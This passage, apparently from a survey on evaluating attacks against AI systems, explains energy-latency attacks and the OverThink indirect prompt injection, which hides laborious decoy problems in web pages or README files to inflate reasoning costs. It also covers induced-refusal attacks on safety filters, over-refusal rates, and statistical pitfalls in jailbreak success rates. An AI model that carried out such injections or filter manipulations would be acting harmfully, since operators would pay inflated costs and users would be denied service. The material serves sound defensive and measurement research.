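
Accuracy matters little for sponge examples because nobody needs the answers. The attack harms the operator, who pays for the computation, and other users waiting for the same hardware. Some of the 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long. Azure gave the translations confidence scores above 0.9, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the attack either.

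The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) found that these attacks had become steadily more effective. But an attacker who can only send queries may need a very long time to find good inputs, partly because the model responds more slowly as the inputs improve.

### Correct answers that cost more

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and harder problems usually take more steps. Users often cannot see these steps, but someone has to pay for them. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise this cost by hiding an unrelated, laborious problem in a web page or document that the model reads. The model works through the problem and then answers the user's question as usual.

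The attack uses indirect prompt injection, but an agent could get perfect scores on all three AgentDojo measures while under attack. It completes the user's task, and no money or data goes to the attacker. Its cost appears only in the number of tokens. Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on five sets of questions, including these:

| Model and questions | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
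|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 (46×) | 100% | 100% |
| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 (13×) | 91% | 95% |
| GPT-5, FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 (6×) | 84% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7, murder mysteries | 670 | 1,810 (3×) | 80% | 66% |

SQuAD and FreshQA consist of factual questions, and the murder mysteries require several steps of reasoning about a long story.

The 46-fold and 13-fold increases both represent about 7,000 extra tokens. The multiple is larger for SQuAD only because its questions normally need so little reasoning. Multiples alone can therefore mislead, so a report should also include the token counts.

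Kumar and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves accuracy, but their results suggest a small decline. Across the 45 combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell in 30, rose in nine and stayed the same in six. On average, it fell by about two percentage points. Individual changes are weak evidence, since one question was worth two points in the reasoning tests. An operator would be unlikely to suspect from a two-point drop in accuracy that an attack had multiplied the computing bill.

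Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so 160 reasoning tokens cost 0.6 cents and 7,440 cost 30 cents. If 1% of a service's requests led the model to read a poisoned page, and each of those used 46 times as many tokens as usual, total token use would rise by 45%, but the other 99% of requests would still be answered at the normal speed. Customers on a flat subscription would not see the extra cost.

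Counting only reasoning tokens can understate how much extra text an attack makes a coding agent generate. Kumar and colleagues hid problems in software projects and counted both reasoning and output tokens. When the problem was in a project's README file, Claude Code used 1.4 times as many reasoning tokens as usual but 2.6 times as many output tokens (6,464 instead of 2,495). Agents under attack sometimes wrote extra files to solve the hidden problem. The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 12.7-fold, for an agent called OpenCode, though the paper's abstract gives 17-fold. Every agent passed all the unit tests, so checking whether the finished software worked would not have revealed the attack.

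Newer models are not necessarily more resistant. On FreshQA, GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens without an attack, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. A higher count under attack means more computation, but it shows greater vulnerability only if the model's count without an attack has not risen as much.

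Kumar and colleagues tried three safety filters, and none flagged the attack, probably because the hidden problems contained nothing harmful. Another defence used a language model to remove irrelevant text from the documents. Against a version of the attack tailored to the document, it brought reasoning back to its normal length but cut accuracy by about half, because it also removed information needed for the answer. A strict limit on reasoning could also lower accuracy, since a model that reaches the limit may return an incomplete answer or none, instead of a complete but slow one.

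### Safety filters that reject harmless requests

Many services check requests with a safety filter, which may be a separate model or built into the main model through training. Most research on attacking these filters concerns jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies the opposite attack, which makes the filter reject harmless requests. This resembles the poisoning attack that makes a spam filter block legitimate mail, but it can work without changing the filter's training. The attacker needs a way to tamper with the victim's requests.

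A complete evaluation has four error rates:

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests accepted | Ordinary misses | Jailbreak success rate |
| Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal | Induced refusal rate |

Over-refusal is the filter's ordinary false positive rate, and developers may deliberately accept some of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that its filters will continue to block some benign or borderline uses as a precaution, though fewer than Fable 5's filters did at launch. The over-refusal rate covers only requests that nobody has tampered with, so even a very low rate is not evidence that a filter resists attacks that induce refusals.

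Zhang, Xiong and Mao measured the share of safe requests that a filter refused under attack. They used only requests that the filter had accepted before the attack, so each refusal counts as an effect of the attack. An evaluator who used a random sample of users' requests would have to subtract the share that the filter refuses without an attack.

An attacker who knew the parameters of Llama Guard 3, a widely available filter, could make it block over 97% of requests in the best conditions. An attacker who could only send it queries made it block 85% under one set of conditions, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons before answering, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model like o1. Another possible reason is that Llama Guard was built only to classify text, while GPT-4o has to refuse while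 answering.

The attack worked better on short requests than on long ones, so an average over both could understate the harm to people who send short requests. If the attack affects a single customer, the relevant figure is that customer's own refusal rate, as with a poisoned biometric account.

Defences must also leave the filter able to detect unsafe requests. Two defences that Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested made the attack less successful, but even without an attack, the filter then detected fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and its false positive rate rose above 10%. A report on induced refusals should therefore include the share of harmful requests that the filter accepts.

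The same trade-off appears in ordinary tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use security tasks but the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. The model may simply have a higher threshold for refusing, so a fair comparison would hold the refusal rate on benign requests constant.

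### One attempt or many

Attack success rates for language models can differ because researchers counted different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the measurements are valid.

The first condition often fails because of the number of attempts. Most studies count the share of goals achieved, not the share of individual attacks that succeed, and a study may make many attempts at each goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

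1 − (1 − p)^k

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The older method got one response per goal, while the new one got 392. A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392. With that many attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two rates do not show which method is better.

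They also sent Llama 2 harmful requests with no jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that made its responses more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best one had a reported success rate of 88% against the same model, with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but a new jailbreak tested with many attempts should at least do better than repeating the plain request.

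A rate for one attempt is not enough to predict the rate for many. In this made-up example, two models each face 100 attacker goals:

| Model | Success rate, 1 attempt | Success rate, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A: 20 goals always succeed and 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| B: every goal succeeds one time in five | 20% | Almost 100% |

Making more attempts doesn't help the attacker against model A, but it lets the attacker achieve nearly every goal against model B. An evaluator can show this difference with a security evaluation curve, with the number of attempts on the horizontal axis.

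The same applies to prompt injection. In AgentDojo, counting a case as a success if any of four injection texts worked raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points over the best single text. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card. This ranks the two models, but estimating how often a persistent attacker would succeed requires a success rate and a number of attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 works and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and about a 63% chance within 1,000.

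### Who judges, and which goals count

AgentDojo uses programs to check the state of the simulated accounts, for example whether money has left the bank. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge as well. Jailbreak studies often have no such check, since success depends on what a response says, so many use a language model or a simple program to judge. The expected success rate is then

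reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly calls harmful. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each:

| Model | TPR | FPR | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

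Model B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Judge errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed, for the same reason that most intrusion alarms are false. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the reported rate would be almost 6%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates for each model can correct the figure:

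α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, the true rate. The evaluator has to estimate TPR and FPR by having people check a sample of responses. The correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close.

The choice of goals can distort the rate even when the judge is perfect. The study of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and the tested models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of these requests were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered the acceptable ones behaved correctly, but the study counted its answers as successful attacks.

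An agent's attack success rate depends on the user's tasks as well as the attacker's goals. *AutoDojo* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking setting without a defence, and the attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to the agent, but in 13.9% where the user had specified the task fully. A benchmark with more open-ended tasks would therefore report a higher rate for the same model and attack. AgentDojo has grown from 629 test cases to more than 900, so rates from 2024 and 2026 are comparable only if they cover the same cases.
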